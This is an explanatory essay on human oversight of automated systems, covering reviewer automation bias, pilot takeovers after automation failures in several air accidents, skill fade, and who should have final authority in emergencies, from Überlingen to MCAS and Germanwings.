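Both methods take more time. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence and 28.9 seconds when they saw only the AI's answer. A radiologist who has to read each scan unaided saves no reading time, and then has to deal with disagreements. People may also dislike these methods. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that forced people to think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

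A reviewer who has committed to a diagnosis may also stick to it when the machine correctly disagrees, and so override a larger share of the machine's correct outputs. Using a formula to combine the two answers, as described earlier, avoids this.

### Confidence signals

An easier approach is to leave the advice in view and tell the reviewer how far to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard tests, and a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation.

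Doctors with these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points, so the signals may recover roughly half the loss, though the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. Both groups in the new trial had the same flawed advice, so it directly tested the signals. It can't show whether the lights or the average accuracy caused the improvement.

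The lights came from three AI models that rated each recommendation, so the hospital has to pay for three more AI judgements per case. A more serious problem is that the models may tend to make the same errors. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, one of the three was GPT-5.1, the model that gave the advice. The others came from different companies, but AI models that learned from similar material may share a mistaken belief about a disease. The researchers inserted the trial's errors on purpose, and other models may spot those more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. When all the models share a mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and has even less reason to look again.

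### Planted test cases

An organisation can also plant known errors in the reviewer's ordinary work and tell the reviewer afterwards whether they caught them. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Reviewers then see errors more often. If a machine errs once in a thousand cases and the organisation plants another 20 errors per thousand, the reviewer sees an error about once in 50 cases.

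The evidence comes mostly from visual search. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. A short burst of practice with common targets and feedback on each answer helped people catch more of the rare targets, even after the feedback stopped. However, the practice made them more willing to report a target without making them better at telling targets from other objects. In a human check, it would therefore increase both the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly overrules.

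Planted errors take up staff time, and someone has to make sure that a fake result never reaches a real patient's record. The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. In return, the organisation learns what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from the other remedies. Measuring this precisely takes a fair number of tests. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 67% to 89%.

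### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

The last remedy is to have people review fewer cases. Suppose a machine makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and 400 of them are in the 2,000 cases where its confidence scores are lowest. The table shows how many errors remain if people review all the cases or only those 2,000, assuming they wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs they see.

| Share of errors the person catches | Review all 10,000 | Review the 2,000 least certain |
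|---|---|---|
| 80% | 290 | 212 |
| 40% | 490 | 372 |

The smaller review leaves fewer errors with a fifth of the work, because the reviewer sees far fewer correct outputs and so wrongly changes fewer of them. One in five of the outputs under review is now wrong, which gives the reviewer more reason to stay alert. The reviewer could use the time saved on the other 8,000 cases to judge the remaining ones without seeing the machine's answer.

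The benefit depends on the machine being less confident in the cases it is more likely to get wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 2,000 cases would contain only 100 of the errors, and even a reviewer who caught 80% of those would leave 458 errors. People may also find the uncertain cases hardest, as with the blurry scans in an earlier section, and would then catch a smaller share of the errors. Sorting worked with real patients in MASAI, but the trial sorted mammograms by cancer risk rather than by the AI's uncertainty, and at least one person read every mammogram.

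Disagreement between models is another possible sign of uncertainty, but using it may not save much work. Lee and colleagues' two models gave different scores to nearly three-quarters of applications, so a university that sent every disagreement to a person would still have to read most applications. It could review only the large disagreements, but would then miss any error both models shared.

The main drawback of selective review is that nobody sees the machine's confident mistakes. In the example, 100 errors go unreviewed, and the organisation may never find out about them. It can estimate how many there are by adding a random sample of confident cases to the reviewers' work without telling them which cases those are. If 1% or 2% of the confident cases are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain only one or two errors on average and may contain none, so finding no errors means little unless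 the sample includes several hundred cases.

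## Preparing pilots and others to take over when automation fails

A takeover happens when a person must assume control from a machine that has failed or reached its limits. A radiologist who doubts a program's answer can look at the scan again, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the aircraft immediately.

To rescue a failing system, a person needs notice of the failure, a correct picture of the situation, enough time, practised skill and working controls. Suppose a car steers itself along a motorway until it meets roadworks that its software can't interpret. The driver needs a warning that the car is about to stop steering, a clear view of the cones and a few seconds to react. The driver must also be skilled enough to steer through a narrow lane, and the wheel has to respond. If any of these is missing, the driver may be unable to prevent a crash.

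### How automation takes away practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a job can make the person's remaining work harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator loses the everyday work that kept their skills fresh, but must still watch for rare faults, which people do badly, and take over when one occurs.

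Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where experienced operators can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments. Novices overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. An expert who has spent years watching a computer do the work may have become a novice. Yet taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually gone wrong with the plant.

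Knowledge also fades without use, and people who learn it only in a classroom may never understand it well. Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants relied on operators who had once done the work by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. In plants under manual control, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency allows no time for this. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly and a controller keeps refilling it, the level looks normal until the leak becomes too fast for the controller to offset.

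The right response to a failure depends on how fast it develops and whether the system can stop safely. If stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended an automatic shutdown. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so something has to keep it stable. When a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is quick enough. If engineers can't make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. For slower failures, operators can rehearse a first response until they do it without thinking, which gives them time to work out what is wrong.

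Operators can keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or by practising in a simulator. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. Training may also have to be most extensive for the most reliable systems, because their operators get the least practice at work.

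### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Three separate units each measured its speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, one unit began sending brief false readings while the other two worked normally. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and the captain began flying by hand.

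Alarms sounded almost continuously, including false warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly or too fast. The captain noticed that the speed and altitude on his display were fluctuating while the other displays were steady, so he relied on those. He also asked a colleague to call back the first officer, who had just left for a break.

Two minutes after the first false readings, the flight computers pushed the nose down. As a safeguard against bad data, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds whenever one unit's angle-of-attack reading differed sharply from the others. The designers had not foreseen that a unit might send several false readings 1.2 seconds apart, and this pattern got past the safeguard. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling.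 At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

A second, gentler dive followed less than three minutes later. The captain then flew by hand, without automatic control of the engines, until he landed at Learmonth in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive.

The crew's actions only partly explain the safe outcome. The computers' dive command lasted less than two seconds and ended without the captain's help, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the design flaw could have led to anything worse. But the captain responded quickly and avoided pulling too hard, which would have caused more violent movements during the recovery. The crew then landed safely, although the warning system was of little use to them.

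The crew could have prevented the first dive only by switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit, and no message indicated this. The ATSB concluded that most crews would not have done it in two minutes. Airbus later issued a procedure for this fault. When the fault recurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and no dive followed. They didn't need more skill than the first crew, because they had a procedure that matched what they were seeing.

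### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet, two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The flight computers kept working, but the crew still had to manage an emergency that their checklist did not fit. They landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later. All 155 people survived, five of them with serious injuries.

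Within about ten seconds, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had turned on the engine ignition and begun starting the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. He then took the controls from the first officer and called for the checklist for losing both engines. The first officer had recently finished training and knew where to find the page.

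Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has far more time, and the crew completed only about a third of it. They never reached the step for starting the auxiliary power unit, so following the list in order would have left it off. Because the captain had started it early, the flight computers stayed in their normal mode, which protects against a stall, where the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Departing from a procedure is often a mistake, but it was useful here, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later commentary on Bainbridge's paper, calls human variability "an indispensable asset".

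The crew had never practised landing without power. In the airline's simulator sessions, both engines failed at 25,000 feet and at least one always restarted. The crew's success depended on general flying skill and on dividing the work so that one pilot flew while the other tried to restart the engines.

No instrument could show the pilots how badly the engines were damaged. The first officer therefore spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them, although the damage could not be fixed from the cockpit.

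The captain judged his position better. Investigators later asked pilots to try to reach a runway in a simulator. The pilots knew what would happen and turned towards an airport immediately, yet they landed successfully in only 8 of 15 attempts. In the one attempt with a realistic 35-second delay for working out what had happened, the landing failed. A single attempt is weak evidence, but the river was also the safer choice if the captain was unsure, because falling short of LaGuardia could have meant crashing in a crowded city.

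The aircraft's protections both helped and hindered him. Under stress he flew more slowly than he intended, and in the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a normal safety margin. The aircraft had a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts took priority and probably silenced it. The stall protection let him pull the stick fully back without stalling, but in the last 50 feet it also weakened the effect of his pull as he tried to raise the nose and soften the landing. The nose came up less than it might have, although the wing was still about 3.5 degrees short of its limit.

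The aircraft hit the water while descending at 12.5 feet per second, which damaged the fuselage. The NTSB attributed the hard landing partly to the low speed and recommended teaching pilots how the protection can weaken their commands. It still considered the protection beneficial overall. Without the protection, a captain pulling back that hard at that speed might have stalled the aircraft.

### Air France flight 447

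The crew of Air France flight 447 crashed an aircraft they could have kept flying. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The times below come from the final report by the BEA, the French accident investigator.

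| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | A copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

When the speed readings disagreed, the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The copilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but he raised it again when the continuous stall warning began. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose so that air flows smoothly over the wing.

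The warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings the warning depended on. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. By the time the captain came back, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the BEA thought it was probably too late to recover.

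The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had working controls, and the autopilot warning had alerted them to a problem, but they received no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. They never identified the stall or used the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The BEA found that pilots had little exposure to stalls when they qualified on the aircraft and none in their regular refresher training. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the copilots also lacked training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

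The pilots had plenty of flying hours. The copilot in the left seat had 6,547, most of them on this type of aircraft. But in the previous three months he had flown 99 hours with only six landings and five take-offs, which is common on long routes. Even more landings and take-offs would not have taught him how an aircraft handles at 35,000 feet.

### What each crew had and lacked

| | Qantas 72 | US Airways 1549 | Air France 447 |
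|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Many alarms, none pointing to the remedy | Immediate | Autopilot warning, but no clear message about airspeed |
| Correct picture | Partial | Good for position, poor for engine damage | Stall never recognised |
| Time | Two minutes before the first dive | Three and a half minutes | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning |
| Practised skill | Good | Good, but no practice for this emergency | Little or no stall practice |
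| Working controls | No response for two seconds | Yes, with nose-up commands weakened | Yes, without stall protection |

More alarms would not have helped these crews much. The Qantas pilots couldn't silence the ones they had, and on flight 1549 a less useful alert probably blocked a more useful one. A good warning identifies the fault or the action to take and continues as long as the danger lasts.

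Having more time also helps less than it might seem to. The Air France crew had longer between the first warning and the crash than the US Airways crew had between the bird strike and landing in the river. But the Air France crew made the situation worse in the first minute, when they mostly needed to keep the aircraft's pitch and thrust steady. Bainbridge wanted operators to rehearse simple responses like this.

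### Rescues that nobody investigates

Three famous flights are a poor guide to how well pilots take over in general. Investigators study crashes and spectacular escapes in detail, but when a crew deals with a fault and lands on time, the only record is often a line in a maintenance log.

Engineers who want to replace pilots need to know both how pilots make errors and how they prevent accidents. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, argues that the industry learns a great deal about pilots' errors and too little about how they prevent accidents every day. The paper cites a 2013 finding by a working group of American regulators and industry experts. The group used reports from trained observers, whom some airlines place in the cockpit, and found that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of normal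 flights.

At that rate, about 200,000 of every million flights would have a malfunction. If crews mishandled one in 100,000 of those malfunctions badly enough to crash, investigators would write long reports on the two crashes, and almost nobody would study the other 199,998 flights. Not all of those flights would count as accidents the pilots prevented, because most malfunctions are minor, and on many flights either a better machine could have done the same job or nothing terrible would have happened anyway.

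The unit that produced false readings on Flight 72 had produced the same kind of false readings on the same aircraft in September 2006. The crew noticed a flickering fault light and switched off the air data after 30 minutes. Maintenance staff tested the unit, found nothing wrong and returned it to service. The ATSB accepted that they had no good reason to investigate further, since the event looked like a nuisance. The airline's log recorded faults by aircraft and equipment type, not by individual unit, which makes it harder to spot a unit that fails again years later.

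The BEA found similar evidence for flight 447 when it examined 17 other events in which crews faced much the same conditions and survived. Few of these crews used the official procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many thought the stall warning was false. Some focused first on controlling the aircraft's pitch and thrust. The Air France crew were not unusual in missing the procedure or doubting the warning, and their sustained nose-up commands seem to have contributed more to the crash. An airline that knew only about the crash might put all its effort into teaching the procedure, although the other crews' experience suggests that steady flying matters more.

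### Evidence that skills fade

Bainbridge supported the claim about lost skills mainly with argument, and later researchers tested it. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reduced the automation available to them. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments had held up fairly well, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers usually handle, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

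Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found more decline in physical skill. In their 2016 study of 126 airline pilots, those who flew long routes, and so landed less often, were less precise when flying an approach by hand. The groups also differed in other ways, so the study can't prove that lack of practice was the cause. Together, the two studies suggest that pilots remember how to control an aircraft but lose some precision, and that working out what is wrong may be the larger problem. That fits flight 447, whose crew could move the controls but didn't understand what the aircraft was doing.

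In medicine, the best-known evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients when working without it. In colonoscopies done without AI, that share fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

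But something other than lost skill could explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as a signal that needs further testing, because other influences can affect before-and-after comparisons. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, or to colonoscopy with or without AI in the second. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, up from 795), which may have left doctors less time for each one.

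Doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found earlier without it, which is a further reason for doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If the AI worked nearly as well in Poland, the later patients probably had fewer adenomas or the doctors were working under worse conditions. Loss of skill could still explain part of the fall. To find out how much, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it.

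Hospitals can take precautions without waiting for that trial. A clinic could schedule some colonoscopies without AI and track each doctor's detection rate, although those patients might lose the benefit of the AI. Doctors could also practice on recorded examinations with known growths, without any patient losing that benefit.

### Rules for practice and proposals for fewer pilots

Aviation regulators have responded to accidents like flight 447 mostly by changing training. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed. The US Federal Aviation Administration also encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, such as during a quiet approach in clear weather. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has given similar advice.

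American and European rules also require recent experience, normally three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The copilot in the left seat of flight 447 had flown the outward journey to Rio partly to meet such a requirement. The rule keeps pilots in practice at landing, but it does little to prepare them for losing the autopilot in cruise or diagnosing a fault when their instruments disagree.

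These skills would matter more with fewer pilots in the cockpit. Under one proposal, a single pilot would stay at the controls during cruise while the other rested, so airlines could operate long flights with two pilots instead of three or more. Research for EASA, published in 2025, did not find enough evidence that this would be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit. The lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, and would have nobody to check their actions. A colleague who had just woken up might also be slow to understand an emergency.

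Flights 72 and 447 show how much can happen before help arrives. The Qantas first officer got back to the cockpit five minutes after the first dive, and by the time the Air France captain returned, the plane was in a stall that was probably beyond recovery. The proposal wouldn't have changed flight 1549, because both pilots would still be at the controls during a climb. A second pilot doesn't guarantee safety, since flight 447 had two at the controls throughout.

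A cockpit with one pilot would be easier to justify if the aircraft could handle the first few minutes of a failure on its own, for example by holding pitch and thrust steady when it loses its airspeed readings. Regulators would then need to test the whole arrangement, including with a lone pilot late in a long night and a colleague who has just been woken. The tests should cover ordinary malfunctions as well as disasters, because ordinary malfunctions would happen far more often.

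## Deciding who has the last word in an emergency

Final authority is the power to decide what to do when a person and a machine disagree. For example, a cockpit alarm may signal a pilot to climb while an air traffic controller tells the pilot to descend. In an emergency there is no time to find out which is right, so designers and regulators have to assign final authority beforehand.

As with Meehl's clinicians and formulas, the choice depends on the cases where the two disagree. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the machine is right. The machine should have the last word if

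q × (cost of wrongly overruling it) > (1 − q) × (cost of wrongly obeying it).

Suppose a fighter jet can pull itself up when it is about to hit the ground. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up, the jet should override the pilot even if it is right in only one disagreement in 100. Now suppose a missile battery's computer classifies an aircraft as hostile, but the crew thinks it is friendly. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is five times as bad as letting an enemy through, the computer would have to be right in more than five disagreements out of six to have the last word.

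Time also matters, because a person who can't act before the crash has no authority in practice, even if the rules grant it. A mistake is more serious if nobody can undo it, as with a missile strike, than if a pilot climbs needlessly and can descend again. Whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right depends on the quality of the machine's sensors and on what the person can see or already knows. Finally, either could be compromised. A broken sensor or a hacker can corrupt the machine's data, and a person can faint, give in to threats or have an improper motive.

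### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. The official German inquiry, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), found no sign that either unit had malfunctioned.

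TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to calculate how soon each will reach its closest point. At high altitude it gives a spoken traffic warning up to 48 seconds before that moment. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, it gives an instruction, called a resolution advisory. The units in the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". Neither crew hears the other's instruction.

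| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller misses the message |
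| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft were descending.

Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The aircraft had started at almost the same height, and each had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided. If the Tupolev had climbed, or even stayed level, the Boeing would have passed well below it. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed below the Boeing. When two crews can't talk to each other, each needs to know which rule the other will follow to make a good decision.

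TCAS was the better choice for that rule because it had better information. The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and was busy with a third aircraft. He didn't know that he was contradicting TCAS, because TCAS didn't send its instructions to the ground. He also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his radar display and cut off his main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him.

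TCAS can reverse its instructions if a crew does the opposite. But the version on these aircraft could do so only once they were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and they descended so closely together that they never reached that separation.

The Tupolev crew had contradictory rules. Guidance from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual described following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvring against TCAS. The crew had also never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The BFU thought that, in principle, the pilot should have the final decision, but concluded that pilots have no better basis for this decision than TCAS provides.

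### What changed after Überlingen

The European rule, which also appears in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, now requires pilots to follow the advisory even if a controller has ordered something else, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. The pilot may disregard the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall or of high ground, for example, take priority, according to IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022). Seeing another aircraft does not justify disregarding the advisory, because that aircraft may not be the one that triggered it.

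Engineers also made TCAS better at coping with a crew that disobeys. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) compared the old and new versions in about 8.4 million simulated encounters, many of them deliberately difficult. When one of two pilots ignored the advisory, the new version prevented 648 near-collisions that the old one had not, and produced 40 new ones. When both pilots obeyed, it prevented none and produced 23. Protecting against disobedient crews therefore slightly raises the risk for obedient ones, though such artificial encounters can't show how often the new version would prevent or produce near-collisions in real traffic.

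Many pilots still don't follow the advisories correctly. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There*, used radar records from over nine million flight hours in Europe. Eight seconds after an advisory, 38% of aircraft were following it and 34% were moving the wrong way. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, 55% of aircraft were following them at that point and 18% were moving the wrong way. The radar data were up to three seconds late and sometimes inaccurate, so some pilots who appeared not to comply may have been responding correctly. Two-thirds of the advisories were orders to level off, which TCAS can issue when two aircraft are heading for different, safe heights, so a pilot may think the order is unnecessary.

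*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a revised study, added a second measure that gave pilots credit if they were changing direction as fast as could be expected. It still found that pilots failed to follow a substantial number of advisories correctly, and that aircraft passed further apart when pilots did follow them. In a two-week sample, about another 2% of airline flights reported that TCAS was out of use or set to give warnings without instructions.

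Some Airbus autopilots can now fly TCAS advisories while the pilots watch, which gives TCAS in practice the authority it already had under the rules.

### Systems that fly the aircraft themselves

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares a jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by the last safe moment, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard without waiting for the pilot's approval. Flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. It often happens because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out in a tight turn. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada within about six months of each other and survived because the system took over.

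Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. These counts are better evidence than most success stories, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died without the system, but they don't include needless pull-ups.

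Pilots have little reason to resent this system's authority. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, and the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. If it activates by mistake, the aircraft usually just climbs for a few seconds when it didn't need to.

If a pilot becomes incapacitated, Garmin's Autoland can choose an airport, announce the emergency by radio, land and stop on the runway. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that it was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers had lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, and Autoland activated automatically. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, both pilots were conscious but chose to leave it on and monitor it because flying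 conditions were complex.

The pilots could have taken back control, so they never had to accept a decision they disagreed with. More than 1,700 aircraft now have Autoland, according to King Air Magazine. One successful landing shows that Autoland can work outside a test, but not how often it would fail. For a passenger whose only pilot has collapsed, even a fairly unreliable system would be better than none.

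### MCAS and the single sensor

Boeing gave an automated system too much authority on its 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

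On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by the KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who didn't correct it enough. All 189 people on board died. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the crew had no way of knowing what was pushing the nose down. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail.

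After the crash, Boeing reminded pilots of that procedure. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut the power when MCAS activated, but they were flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that it was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered with the existing procedures, partly by reducing thrust.

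MCAS almost never had to act on a normal flight, so when it kept counteracting a pilot's inputs, the sensor was usually wrong. In the earlier formula, q was close to zero and the harm from deferring to MCAS was a crash.

The US Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the design. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the tail so far that pilots can't hold the nose up with the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator for an MCAS fault. With two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but can't identify the correct reading, so it leaves the decision to the pilots. With a third, it could reject a reading that disagreed with the other two, although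 Qantas flight 72 had three sensors and its computers still acted on false readings.

### Germanwings and the locked door

Giving the pilot the last word assumes that the pilot wants to land safely. Although improper motives are usually financial, a pilot may also want to crash the plane.

The BEA's *Final Report* (2016) on Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015, describes how the co-pilot waited until the captain had left the cockpit and, within about 30 seconds, changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He ignored calls from controllers, the door buzzer and violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps ten minutes after he changed the setting, killing all 150 people on board.

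Airlines strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Crew members outside can enter an emergency code in case the pilots have collapsed, but someone inside can block it with a switch, because an attacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code. Whoever is in the cockpit therefore has final authority over the door. The BEA left this unchanged because it considered an attack from outside the greater risk, according to FlightGlobal.

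The European regulator, EASA, recommended that two people always be in the cockpit, so a flight attendant would take the place of a pilot who left. A second person could open the door and might deter a pilot who was waiting to be alone. According to a BEA summary, the Germanwings co-pilot had practised his autopilot settings on the previous flight, also while alone.

A flight attendant required to be the second person in the cockpit may not recognise a dangerous autopilot setting or be strong enough to stop a pilot. The rule also gives more people access to the cockpit, and the door may stay open longer while they change places. FlightGlobal reports that EASA replied that it knew of no incident caused by a cabin crew member with temporary access, and that some airlines had added security checks. The BEA did not recommend making a second person compulsory, according to Euronews' *Germanwings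 crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). EASA later let airlines decide whether to keep the rule, and Lufthansa's airlines dropped it in 2017.

A rule against leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit works only if crews follow it. In 2013, the captain of a LAM Mozambique flight locked out his first officer and crashed in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board. Investigators found that the crew had broken the airline's rule.

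Remote control might have saved the Germanwings passengers. Controllers first questioned the descent about seven minutes before the crash, which could have been long enough for someone on the ground to take over. But a crew that doesn't answer may have a broken radio or be busy with a real emergency, and a mistaken takeover could cause a crash. A remote link would also give hackers a target, and someone who broke into it might be able to attack many aircraft at once, rather than the one a murderous pilot can destroy.

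An automatic system like Auto GCAS would not need a link. The Germanwings aircraft gave a spoken terrain warning 25 seconds before impact, but the autopilot continued the descent that the co-pilot had selected. A system that automatically steered away from terrain could have prevented the crash. However, to stop a pilot who wanted to crash, designers would have to remove the override, which pilots need in case the system has a fault like the one in MCAS. Designers would need to be confident that false activations would kill fewer people than pilots who crash deliberately, and such pilots are very rare.

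Most of the BEA's recommendations aimed to keep unfit pilots out of the cockpit. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended hospital treatment, but nobody told the airline or the authorities. The BEA recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality, and more support for pilots who fear losing their income if they report an illness.

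### Missile warnings and friendly aircraft

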